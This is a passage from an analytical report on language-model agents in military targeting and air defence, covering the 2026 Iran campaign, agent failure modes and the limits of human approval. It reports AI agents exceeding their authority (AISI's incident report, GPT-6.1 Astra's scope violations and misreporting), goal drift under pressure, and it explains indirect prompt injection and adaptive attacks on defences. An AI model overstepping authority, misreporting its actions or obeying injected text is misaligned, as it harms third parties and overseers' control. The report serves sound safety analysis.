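US military staff used a language model in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven contained the language model Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has been in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use.

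The best-known figure is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but sources disagree about whether it counts targets Claude suggested or targets US forces hit. Kane and Chaudhry, in War on the Rocks, write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Decoder also attributes about 1,000 suggestions to Claude. But Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Both versions could be true if Claude ranked more targets than it produced coordinates for, or later writers may have merged the two numbers. No public Pentagon document appears to give Claude's share.

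Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, citing Pentagon data. This figure covers the whole campaign, including any strikes on targets that staff found without AI.

According to Air Force Times, the system ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Much of this resembles the last steps of the air-defence agent's task. None of these accounts describes Claude ordering or launching an attack, and they don't make clear whether it chose its own queries, as an agent would, or answered staff requests one at a time. The campaign is therefore evidence that a military will use a language model for decision support at great speed, but not that an agent can safely act alone.

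At this volume, even small error rates matter. The table below is calculated from assumed rates, as nobody has published the real one. An error here means a wrong target that gets past every check. The last row uses the air-defence cell's limit of one hazardous recommendation in 15,000.

| Assumed error rate | Expected errors in 1,000 targets | Expected errors in 13,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 130 |
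| 0.1% | 1 | 13 |
| 1 in 15,000 | 0.07 | 0.9 |

The table doesn't predict casualties, because some errors would lead to strikes on empty ground and others would kill people. Several strikes can also hit one target, so one mistake in the target list could produce several wrong strikes.

The most recent public test result for Maven, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, dates from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. This result can't substitute for the missing error rate, because it predates the campaign by about two years and measures object recognition, not target ranking or the drafting of justifications. Staff may also have rejected many of the wrong identifications. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts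 has closed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. About 260 pupils were there that Saturday morning, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that about 120 children were killed, while Klare reports that more than 170 people were killed, most of them students.

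A preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike on the school, The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school had been walled off from the base by 2016, a decade before the strike. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old data shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires.

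Later reports give two different explanations for why the old data was still in use, and both could be true. According to the Los Angeles Times account in The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but staff missed the note and their computer systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In July critics were still calling on Washington to release the investigation's findings.

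No public finding shows that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target, or that either contributed to the mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it turned that intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, but it is a legal argument about how such systems work, not the result of an inquiry. To confirm it, investigators would have to show that the software handled this target and that staff checked the target less carefully as a result. If CNN's sources are right, people also had warnings that they could have acted on without AI.

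An agent with access to the analyst's note could have flagged its conflict with the old record in seconds, but one connected only to the outdated database would have repeated the mistake. Similarly, an agent in the air-defence cell with an old list of protected sites could complete all ten steps as designed and still give the duty officer a wrong recommendation. A test on clean, current records would not reveal this problem. A buyer could require every draft to show the date of each record it relies on, and require the agent to hand over the case when an important record is too old.

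## Why agents fail on long tasks against an adversary

The Air Force has published the share of valid options its tools produced, but not how they produced the invalid ones. Researchers have studied why civilian agents fail by reading the records of failed runs step by step. These agents mostly did programming, office work and puzzles, so their failure rates don't carry over to an air-defence cell, but the causes probably do because they come from the way engineers build agents.

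Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published an early classification of agent failures, which researchers still use, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. With six expert annotators, they examined more than 200 tasks on seven popular systems in which several agents share the work. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Changes to the design raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another, and they conjectured that better models alone would not be enough. The failure rates are now out of date, because the models of early 2025 are several generations old.

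Finding the cause of a failure takes some judgement. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software experience independently read the same records. All three picked the same failing step in about 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges also disagree, even with identical inputs and the same definition of failure. If a supplier reports that most of its agent's errors begin at track matching, a buyer should ask who decided that and how often a second reader agreed.

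### Errors that later steps treat as fact

Suppose a report reaches the cell with one wrong digit in a call sign, so the call sign matches nothing in the flight-plan database. The agent substitutes a similar call sign and adds the result to its running record without marking the substitution as a guess. If the flight with the similar call sign landed an hour ago, the agent will conclude that the unknown aircraft has no valid flight plan. The mistake happens at step four, the check of flight plans, but the duty officer first sees it at step nine, stated as fact in the draft.

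*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents at work and found this kind of substitution in several model families. Agents also guessed how a database was organised instead of looking. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), groups of agents worked on puzzles such as crosswords, seating plans and mazes. When they failed, they often stated incomplete or incorrect information as fact, or made a move without confirming the layout. As *MAESTRO* points out, wrong runs often finish without any error signal, so the orchestrator has nothing to react to.

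Later steps could catch these mistakes but often don't. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents whose later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines 3,211 failed runs and attributes them less to the first error than to the failure to repair it, verify it or reach sound agreement. The study left out successful runs, so it can't show how often such checks work.

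Newer models have not removed this cause, since the 2026 studies still find it. Better design can reduce it. For example, the orchestrator can require a source for every value and reject any call sign that does not appear in the original report. Ordinary software does that check, and it works the same way every time.

### Run-to-run variation

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, its choices can differ between runs. If the air-defence agent queries a different radar first at step two, the draft at step nine may differ or arrive 30 seconds later. An officer who sees only one draft can't know whether a second run would have recommended something else.

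Variation between runs also makes improvements hard to confirm. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the difference between repeated runs. If a supplier claims that a second agent adds three percentage points of reliability, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

Better models have barely improved consistency, as the Princeton group's scores showed. Designers can do more by setting the order of queries in ordinary code and letting the model choose only where a choice is useful. The agent then loses some of the flexibility that distinguished it from older software, and will follow the set order even when it would be better to query another sensor first.

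### Old memory and stored guesses

Davidovic describes agents that could remember where each sensor worked well and how far to trust it. If the coastal radar gave false returns during last week's storm, such an agent might still discount it on a clear day and attach a report to the wrong track at step three. An agent might also store a guess, such as a note that a helicopter is "probably the hospital flight". If "probably" is lost in a later summary, the next watch's agent could use the note at step six to propose an identity.

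The fault shows up as a gradual change in the agent's recommendations. Richard and colleagues write that an agent's earlier interpretations can persist after somebody has tried to correct them, so correcting one entry may not be enough. If the duty officer changes a label at step ten, the agent may keep three other conclusions that depended on the old label. In the memory tests that the paper reviews, agents also often failed to retain information they needed about causes and objectives over long tasks.

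Better models may add to the problem, because the designs that do best on long tasks increasingly rely on stored memory. A designer can limit the damage by giving each note an expiry time, storing observations separately from inferences, and deleting anything based on a note that turns out to be wrong. Wiping the memory before every case would remove most of the risk, but the incoming watch would lose the continuity that made the agent attractive.

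### Misread intent and goal drift

Before a relief flight arrives, the duty officer tells the agent to "keep the northern corridor clear", meaning that it should report anything that enters. The agent could instead think it has been told to get aircraft out of the corridor, and at step seven it would then list an interception ahead of a radio call.

Drift happens more slowly, as an agent's priorities shift during a task. An agent that must identify aircraft carefully but also finish each case in two minutes may start to favour speed during a busy watch and skip a second sensor query at step two. Davidovic describes how an agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector could split the order into goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorder them whenever a new track appeared. Commanders would often want this, but Richard and colleagues point out that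 a change of priority looks the same from outside whether it follows new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent.

In the studies reviewed, agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals in long sessions or under pressure from their surroundings. When testers added pressure to deliver results, many leading models broke their constraints, and newer generations did not reliably do better. Agents with high overall success could also be slow to adapt when the goal did change. For example, if the officer learns halfway through a case that the aircraft may be carrying wounded people, the agent might keep looking for an interceptor.

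Neither better models nor better design has clearly reduced drift, and testers have no standard way to measure it. The air-defence agent is less likely to drift than one that plans a campaign over several weeks, because each of its cases lasts a minute or two and ends in the same kind of draft. Starting every case afresh with the officer's current orders, in fixed wording, should reduce the risk further.

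### Wrong tool calls

An agent with a sound plan can still get a detail wrong when it queries another program. Pilots file flight plans in Coordinated Universal Time, while a cell may log its reports in local time. An agent that enters local time at step four searches the wrong hours, finds nothing and records an airliner as having no flight plan. The empty result is a valid answer from the database, so no error appears. Confusing feet with metres at step eight could similarly hide a friendly aircraft in the same airspace.

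A badly formed query is usually less dangerous because the database rejects it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* found malformed calls, endless repetition and inconsistent recovery from errors on demanding tasks. *MAESTRO* found that each model failed in its own way, so a supplier who replaces the model may replace familiar tool errors with ones the engineers haven't prepared for.

Models and system design have both improved in this area. In the Princeton tests, most models recovered well from error messages. Ordinary code can also check a query's format and convert its units before the agent sends it, but it can't easily detect a well-formed query about the wrong aircraft.

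### Errors passed between agents

When several agents share a task, one can drop a qualification as it passes its results to the next. In the cell, a tracking agent might write "possible match on one radar", an identification agent might shorten this to "matched", and a drafting agent might then write that radar confirms the track. Richard and colleagues write that an error carries more authority each time another agent relays it, and that whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

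A wrong description of the overall situation could spread furthest. In Davidovic's account of a system for combining sensor data, one model writes a short statement of context, such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area", which the other parts of the system use to interpret their own data. If the vehicles are ambulances, all of those parts will interpret their data using the same wrong assumption.

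Agents that review one another's work can also abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Suppose that at step six only one of three agents finds the airliner's flight plan. The other two might persuade it to agree that the aircraft is hostile, and the duty officer would probably find that unanimous answer more convincing than a single agent's guess.

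Changes to system design have helped more than better models. Fixed data fields preserve qualifications such as "one radar only", and when agents disagree, the orchestrator can report the disagreement to the officer instead of a consensus. A buyer can also ask whether the job needs several agents. People in different staff sections used to catch some contradictions by talking to one another, and Richard and colleagues warn that this checking disappears when an orchestrator coordinates the sections instead.

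### Actions outside the agent's authority

A scope violation is an action that an agent's users did not authorise. Suppose the second sensor doesn't respond at step two, and the agent redirects a surveillance drone to get a better look. The final draft may be correct, but another unit has lost the use of its drone. That is still a failure for the people who depend on the drone, but it appears only in the record of the agent's actions. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent uses whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander meant to grant it.

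The clearest recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber-security tests took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

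These rates are weak evidence of how often the air-defence agent would exceed its authority. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, had some of the developers' safety filters switched off, and didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It can't yet establish when the agents acted knowing that the targets were real. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left material that later agents found and used.

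AISI attributes agents going out of bounds mainly to their persistence in pursuing the assigned task. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. This matters to a buyer because an air-defence agent will often meet obstacles, such as a silent sensor or a locked database, and it needs to stop at them.

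OpenAI's recent models show that a newer version can be worse at staying within its authorised scope. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. Later that month it cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also misreported what it had done, which would be a particular risk for a duty officer who relies on the draft's list of completed checks.

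Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within scope. The cell faces the same trade-off, because an agent that gives up at every obstacle would leave the staff with most of the work, while a very persistent one might look for ways around its limits.

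Better models have therefore reduced scope violations unevenly. Restrictions outside the model are more dependable, because an agent with no tool for redirecting drones can't redirect one. Both organisations responded with such restrictions. AISI is tightening network controls and adding live monitoring. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

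### What an adversary adds

The failures described so far all come from accident or from the agent's own behaviour. An enemy can cause many of them on purpose by controlling part of the agent's input.

| What the agent receives | What goes wrong | How it shows | First step affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings from a decoy | The agent identifies the decoy as a real aircraft | Readings that agree with one another | 2 |
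| A false report | The agent records a claim as an observation | A plausible case file with no independent support | 1 |
| Jammed or missing data | The agent records "no answer" as "nothing there" | An empty field that looks like a completed check | 2 or 4 |
| Text written to look like an instruction | The agent follows the enemy's text instead of the officer's orders | Changed behaviour without a software fault | Any step that reads outside text |

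Decoys, false reports and jamming are much older than AI, and they deceive people too. An agent might catch some deceptions that a tired analyst would miss. Davidovic gives the example of a drone feed, a patrol report and an intercepted fuel request that imply different numbers of vehicles. A language-model agent could flag the disagreement as significant in itself, whereas older software would tend to average the figures or discard one.

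But agents are also easily distracted. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* found that irrelevant data in an agent's record led it to reason wrongly, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. A crowded sky produces plenty of irrelevant data, and an enemy can add more. A deception that works on one agent will also tend to work on its copies in other cells.

Better models alone can't overcome decoys and jamming. If every available sensor shows the same false aircraft, even a model that interprets the data perfectly will be wrong. The remedy is mostly system design, using sensors that work on different principles and a record format that keeps "no answer" distinct from "nothing there".

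### Text that an agent reads as an instruction

An adversary can also plant instructions in the material an agent retrieves, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. This problem is newer and specific to systems built on language models. Conventional software keeps commands and data apart, but a language model processes the officer's orders, the rules of engagement and everything its tools have returned as text in the same running record. Nothing reliably prevents a sentence in a retrieved document from having the effect of an order.

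In the air-defence cell, the text could arrive in the remarks field of a flight plan or in a report forwarded from another headquarters. Format checks would not stop it, because its length, type and character set can all be valid. The agent might then skip a check, change a label or act outside its scope, and the draft could still read normally.

Public measurements of how often attacks on AI agents succeed come mainly from civilian settings. In one set of tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published in late 2025, about one injection attempt in 20 succeeded, and about one in three attackers succeeded when they had ten attempts. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra resists injected instructions better than its predecessor. No public test appears to measure how often injected text, decoys or jamming succeed against an agent in a command-and-control role.

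Tests can also make defences look better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against injected instructions and related attacks. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But when attackers adapted to each defence, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers had tested against a fixed set of attacks, and a real enemy will try others.

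Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it, and system design mainly limits the consequences. An agent that can only read records and write a draft may still mislead the duty officer, but injected text can't make it send an order.

### Why a peacetime average says little

Suppose an agent makes one hazardous recommendation per 15,000 tracks, the limit set for the cell earlier, and all of these errors come from one unusual combination of inputs that always misleads it. In ordinary traffic of 500 tracks a day, that combination would occur by chance about once a month. An enemy who discovered it could produce it ten times in one night, causing as many hazardous recommendations as the cell would otherwise expect in ten months.

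The peacetime figure would have been an accurate average over ordinary traffic, but the enemy has changed the inputs. A larger sample of ordinary traffic would make the average more precise but would not help much, because it would still contain few of the cases an enemy would choose.

An enemy can find an input that works by trying repeatedly, without understanding why it works. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and about 95% after 60. In Anthropic's tests, at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. This is far above the rate for a single attempt, but somewhat below 40%, probably because no attempt works in some situations.

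What an enemy can learn this way is limited. It usually can't see the agent's drafts, so it may not know which attempts worked, and each attempt may reveal something to the defenders. These limits are weaker if the agent runs on a commercial model, because the enemy may be able to buy access to the same model and rehearse in private. The cell's own tools, data and instructions would still differ from those used in the rehearsal. That gives the agent's buyer a reason to keep them secret, but not to assume they will stay secret.

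An agent's average failure rate in peacetime can't support a claim that hazardous recommendations will stay below 1 in 15,000 in wartime. To assess that claim, a buyer needs to know how the agent performs against people who are trying to make it fail. A commander can still use the peacetime rate to estimate how much work the agent will create on a normal day, and an agent that fails on ordinary traffic is unlikely to do better under attack.

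## How far human approval makes up for agent errors

Human approval makes up for only the errors that the reviewer notices. No published study appears to have measured how often military staff catch errors made by agents built on language models. Accident inquiries and experiments with simpler systems suggest that the catch rate depends on reviewers' information, time and training. Buyers therefore can't assume that human approval will catch a fixed share of errors.

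### How the catch rate changes the target

The air-defence cell's limit is one hazardous recommendation in 15,000 tracks. Suppose the authority applies that limit only to the recommendations the duty officer accepts. If officers catch a share c of the hazardous drafts, the highest acceptable rate for the agent is

1 / (15,000 × (1 − c))

If officers catch 90% of hazardous recommendations, the agent is allowed one in every 1,500 tracks, ten times as many as without review. The table gives the limit for other catch rates. Its last column shows how many hazardous recommendations the officers miss if the agent makes ten in 15,000 tracks.

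| Hazardous drafts that officers catch | Highest acceptable rate for the agent | Hazardous drafts accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 15,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 in 7,500 | 5 |
| 80% | 1 in 3,000 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 in 150 | 0.1 |

If officers catch only 50% of the agent's errors under heavy load, down from 90%, five times as many get through. A busy cell also handles more drafts. At 2,000 tracks a day, the same agent would make about 40 hazardous recommendations in 30 days. Officers who caught half of them would accept about 20, compared with one in a normal month.

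An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of drafts arrive in quiet hours, when officers catch 90% of the hazardous ones, and 10% arrive in busy hours, when they catch half. The average catch rate over all drafts is 86%, so we would expect 1.4 of the ten hazardous drafts to get through. But if the agent writes five of those ten in busy hours, we would expect three to get through. Testers should therefore measure the catch rate in the conditions where the agent produces most of its hazardous drafts.

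The cell can't work out the catch rate from its own logs, because they record the drafts officers rejected but not the errors nobody noticed. Most of the rejected drafts may also have been sound. If officers wrongly reject 2% of the day's 500 drafts, that is ten a day, while the agent makes a hazardous recommendation only once every three days. The logs would then contain more than 30 wrong rejections for every catch.

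The formula also leaves out the hazards that officers add. If officers turned one harmless draft in 15,000 into a dangerous decision, those decisions alone would use up the limit.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. An officer who sees only the agent's draft can check whether it contradicts itself, but not whether it is true. If the draft wrongly says an airliner has no flight plan, a call to civil air traffic control could expose the mistake, but only if somebody answers in time.

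The time an officer has to check each draft depends partly on the number of tracks. With 500 tracks a day, a single officer on watch has just under three minutes for each. With 2,000, the average falls to 43 seconds, and tracks rarely arrive at even intervals. The officer could concentrate on the few drafts that move towards the use of force. If ten of the 500 did so, ten minutes on each would take less than two hours, although an approaching aircraft may not allow ten minutes. The other 490 would get little attention, including any that put a wrong label into the shared picture or wrongly identify an attacker as an airliner.

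Reviewers need to know how the agent tends to fail, as well as how to recognise a hostile aircraft. They also need the authority to reject a draft without first proving it wrong. If a commander asks reviewers to justify every rejection but no approvals, approval becomes the easier choice, especially at the end of a long watch.

Fast operations make careful human approval harder. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that checking that a new tool works may at first take up the time it saves, which tempts organisations to skip the checks. Their essay is an opinion piece with no measurements.

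### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Official inquiries into older systems describe what happens when reviewers lack these conditions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado that a Patriot battery mistook for an anti-radiation missile in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the 2003 campaign. The first four rows below come from the British inquiry and the last from the American review.

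| What a reviewer needs | What the inquiries found |
|---|---|
| Independent information | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Time | The crew had about one minute to decide |
| Competence | The crew were fully trained, but on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms |
| Authority to refuse | The crew could hold fire, but their training was to engage early and trust the system |
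| Manageable number of cases | Patriot units engaged nine missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 friendly flights |

The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of query. The software counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile, and the crew had little other information, so the missing reply misled both. An air-defence agent and a duty officer who rely on the same reply could similarly fail together.

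The inquiry's findings suggest that human review could have helped. It concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had seen more of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second loss, of a US Navy F/A-18, shows that more reviewers do not always help. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Reviewers who miss the same errors add no protection, and their agreement makes a wrong answer more convincing. The newspaper says the command centre ordered the launch, whereas Hawley describes it as unintended.

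The Defense Science Board found that Patriot was operated largely automatically, as would be needed under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, but recommended more operator oversight and control. An Army briefing had already recommended manual operation, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

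On 3 July 1988, human error led the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a fight with Iranian gunboats, killing 290 people. The Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis combat system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew believed that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter, but it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

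The captain whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner depended on what others told him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed on. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the mistaken claim that the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A duty officer who reads an agent's draft is in a similar position to the captain.

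None of these cases involved a language model. Patriot classified objects by fixed criteria and displayed a symbol, whereas an agent can write a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons might help an officer find a mistake, or they might make the mistake more persuasive. The inquiries also don't show how often crews catch a wrong classification, because they examined shootdowns and not the occasions when a crew rejected one.

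### Experiments with advice that is sometimes wrong

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After they answered, most received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

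Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little familiarity with AI leads to overconfidence in it. If the same pattern holds for military staff, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without making them better at catching its errors.

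Changing an answer could be reasonable, because the advice was often right. On average, participants got only 53% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. A trained duty officer would probably be more accurate without help.

In the closest study of military staff, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and performance in practice.

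Military staff may catch fewer of an agent's errors than the figure of about 92% suggests. The cadets answered before they saw any advice, while the duty officer would read the agent's draft first. The figures also seem to include pictures that people had already misidentified, and someone whose first answer matched the wrong advice couldn't switch to it. The cadets also had reason to be suspicious because about half of the advice they received was wrong, whereas an officer who sees one hazardous draft in 1,500 may approve hundreds of good ones before reaching it.

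Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This effect could cancel out some or all of an improvement in the agent. If the agent halved its hazardous errors from ten to five in 15,000 tracks, but its officers relaxed and caught 80% of them instead of 90%, one error would get through, as before. A catch rate measured with an older version of an agent may therefore be too high for a more accurate one.

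The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5% of the time) than when told that these were unfinished (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. A supplier's claim of extensive testing could similarly make officers less careful, whether or not it was true.

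The study can't show that military education caused the difference, because the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets knew more about AI and scored 77% during practice. Still, the results are some evidence that future officers can resist bad advice better than most people their age. The study did not test whether people notice a problem that the software fails to mention, which people in the cell would need to do when an agent leaves out a friendly aircraft.

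### Davidovic's argument that approval comes too late

Davidovic argues that even a reviewer with plenty of time and training may have little left to judge. Governments and scholars want human judgement in the kill chain to make weapons safer, keep somebody responsible, respect human dignity and keep institutions stable. She proposes a minimum requirement that should serve all these aims. A person's judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for what happened.

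She adds that the reason a force struck one target and not another usually lies in the data and in how staff combined and interpreted it. A language-model agent that does this work decides which sensors to query, which conflicts to resolve and when to ask a person. It therefore takes over much of the power to form the beliefs behind a decision and to make morally significant choices.

In the air-defence cell, the agent might treat one radar track as sufficient and skip the second sensor. The officer could review the draft carefully and still approve a mistake that the second sensor would have revealed. The skipped query, which the officer never knew about, would best explain the result. Davidovic concludes that some uses of these agents can't be justified under current and foreseeable conditions, particularly combining sensor data and managing battles where lives are at stake. She accepts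 that other uses may remain compatible with human control.

Davidovic agrees that people need not make every decision, but she argues that an agent which revises its plans and draws on its memory can end up too far from anyone's original intent, even if people exercised judgement when they designed and tested it. Neither the developer's intent nor the commander's would then explain the outcome.

Another objection is that people could monitor the agent while it works. She replies that the agent processes too much data too quickly for people to follow, so another AI system would have to monitor it. The people overseeing that system would be judging whether the agent was working properly rather than whether the aircraft was hostile.

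The objection closest to official policy is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who receives evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that the accused was seen nearby and owns the type of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but she makes that mistake because of what the officer left out.

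The comparison fits missing evidence well, but it also applies to human staff. The captain of the Vincennes acted on what his crew told him, but that doesn't mean captains can't exercise judgement. Davidovic could answer that a person who filters evidence can be questioned and held responsible, but this would not show that an agent filters evidence less safely than people do.

Her argument also applies less to an agent with a fixed list of checks and a reviewer who can open the original records than to one that chooses its own sources across a whole theatre of war. She writes that a language model would have to interpret even explicit rules for when to call a person, but an orchestrator can enforce such rules with ordinary code. For example, the code can require a query to the second sensor and hand the case to a person if no answer arrives. Davidovic herself recommends controls that no language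 model interprets.

Davidovic thinks a ban on the uses she regards as unsuitable is unrealistic. She proposes that governments stop relying on human approval as a central safeguard, test people and agents together, and limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She calls a final human sign-off "window dressing" when an agent has displaced that judgement.

### The case that AI improves human judgement

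Some former commanders think AI can give people more information to base their decisions on. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. He supports using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. The duty officer, for example, might get a draft that includes a flight plan or a second radar reading that nobody would otherwise have had time to find.

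Votel's experience is a reasonable challenge to Davidovic, because people also miss evidence, and no commander chose which reports his analysts would fail to read. An agent's omissions should be compared with those of an overworked staff, but nobody appears to have published that comparison for a military agent.

More analysis can also mean more decisions, which leaves less time for each. Schogol cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that US forces used AI in the Iran campaign to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is 500 a day, the same rate at which the imaginary cell receives tracks. Many people can work in parallel, so this rate doesn't mean that each target got three minutes of review. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that AI leaves less time to intervene and that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military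 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Which disagreements data could settle

Reliability data could settle much of the argument about safety. Testers could give similar groups of officers the same recorded tracks, let only some groups use the agent, and count the hazardous decisions in each group. If the officers with the agent made fewer, even in crowded conditions and with deceptive inputs, Votel's view would have strong support for that task. If they made more, the agent could not be defended on the grounds that a person makes the final decision.

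An experiment could also test Davidovic's claim about missing evidence by giving some officers only the agent's draft and others the full record, with enough time to read it. If the two groups often reached different decisions, the agent's choice of evidence would be shaping the result. Close agreement would suggest that the drafts contained what mattered, but not that the officers who read them had exercised much judgement of their own.

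A test can't establish how involved a person must be before it is fair to hold them responsible, or whether human dignity requires a person to weigh the evidence before a force kills someone. Both questions would remain even if the agent never made a mistake. The American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't answer them either, so the authority that fields the agent has to take a position. It can postpone that choice if the agent fails the safety test, because a low catch rate is reason enough not to buy the agent.

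## Testing an agent before it is fielded

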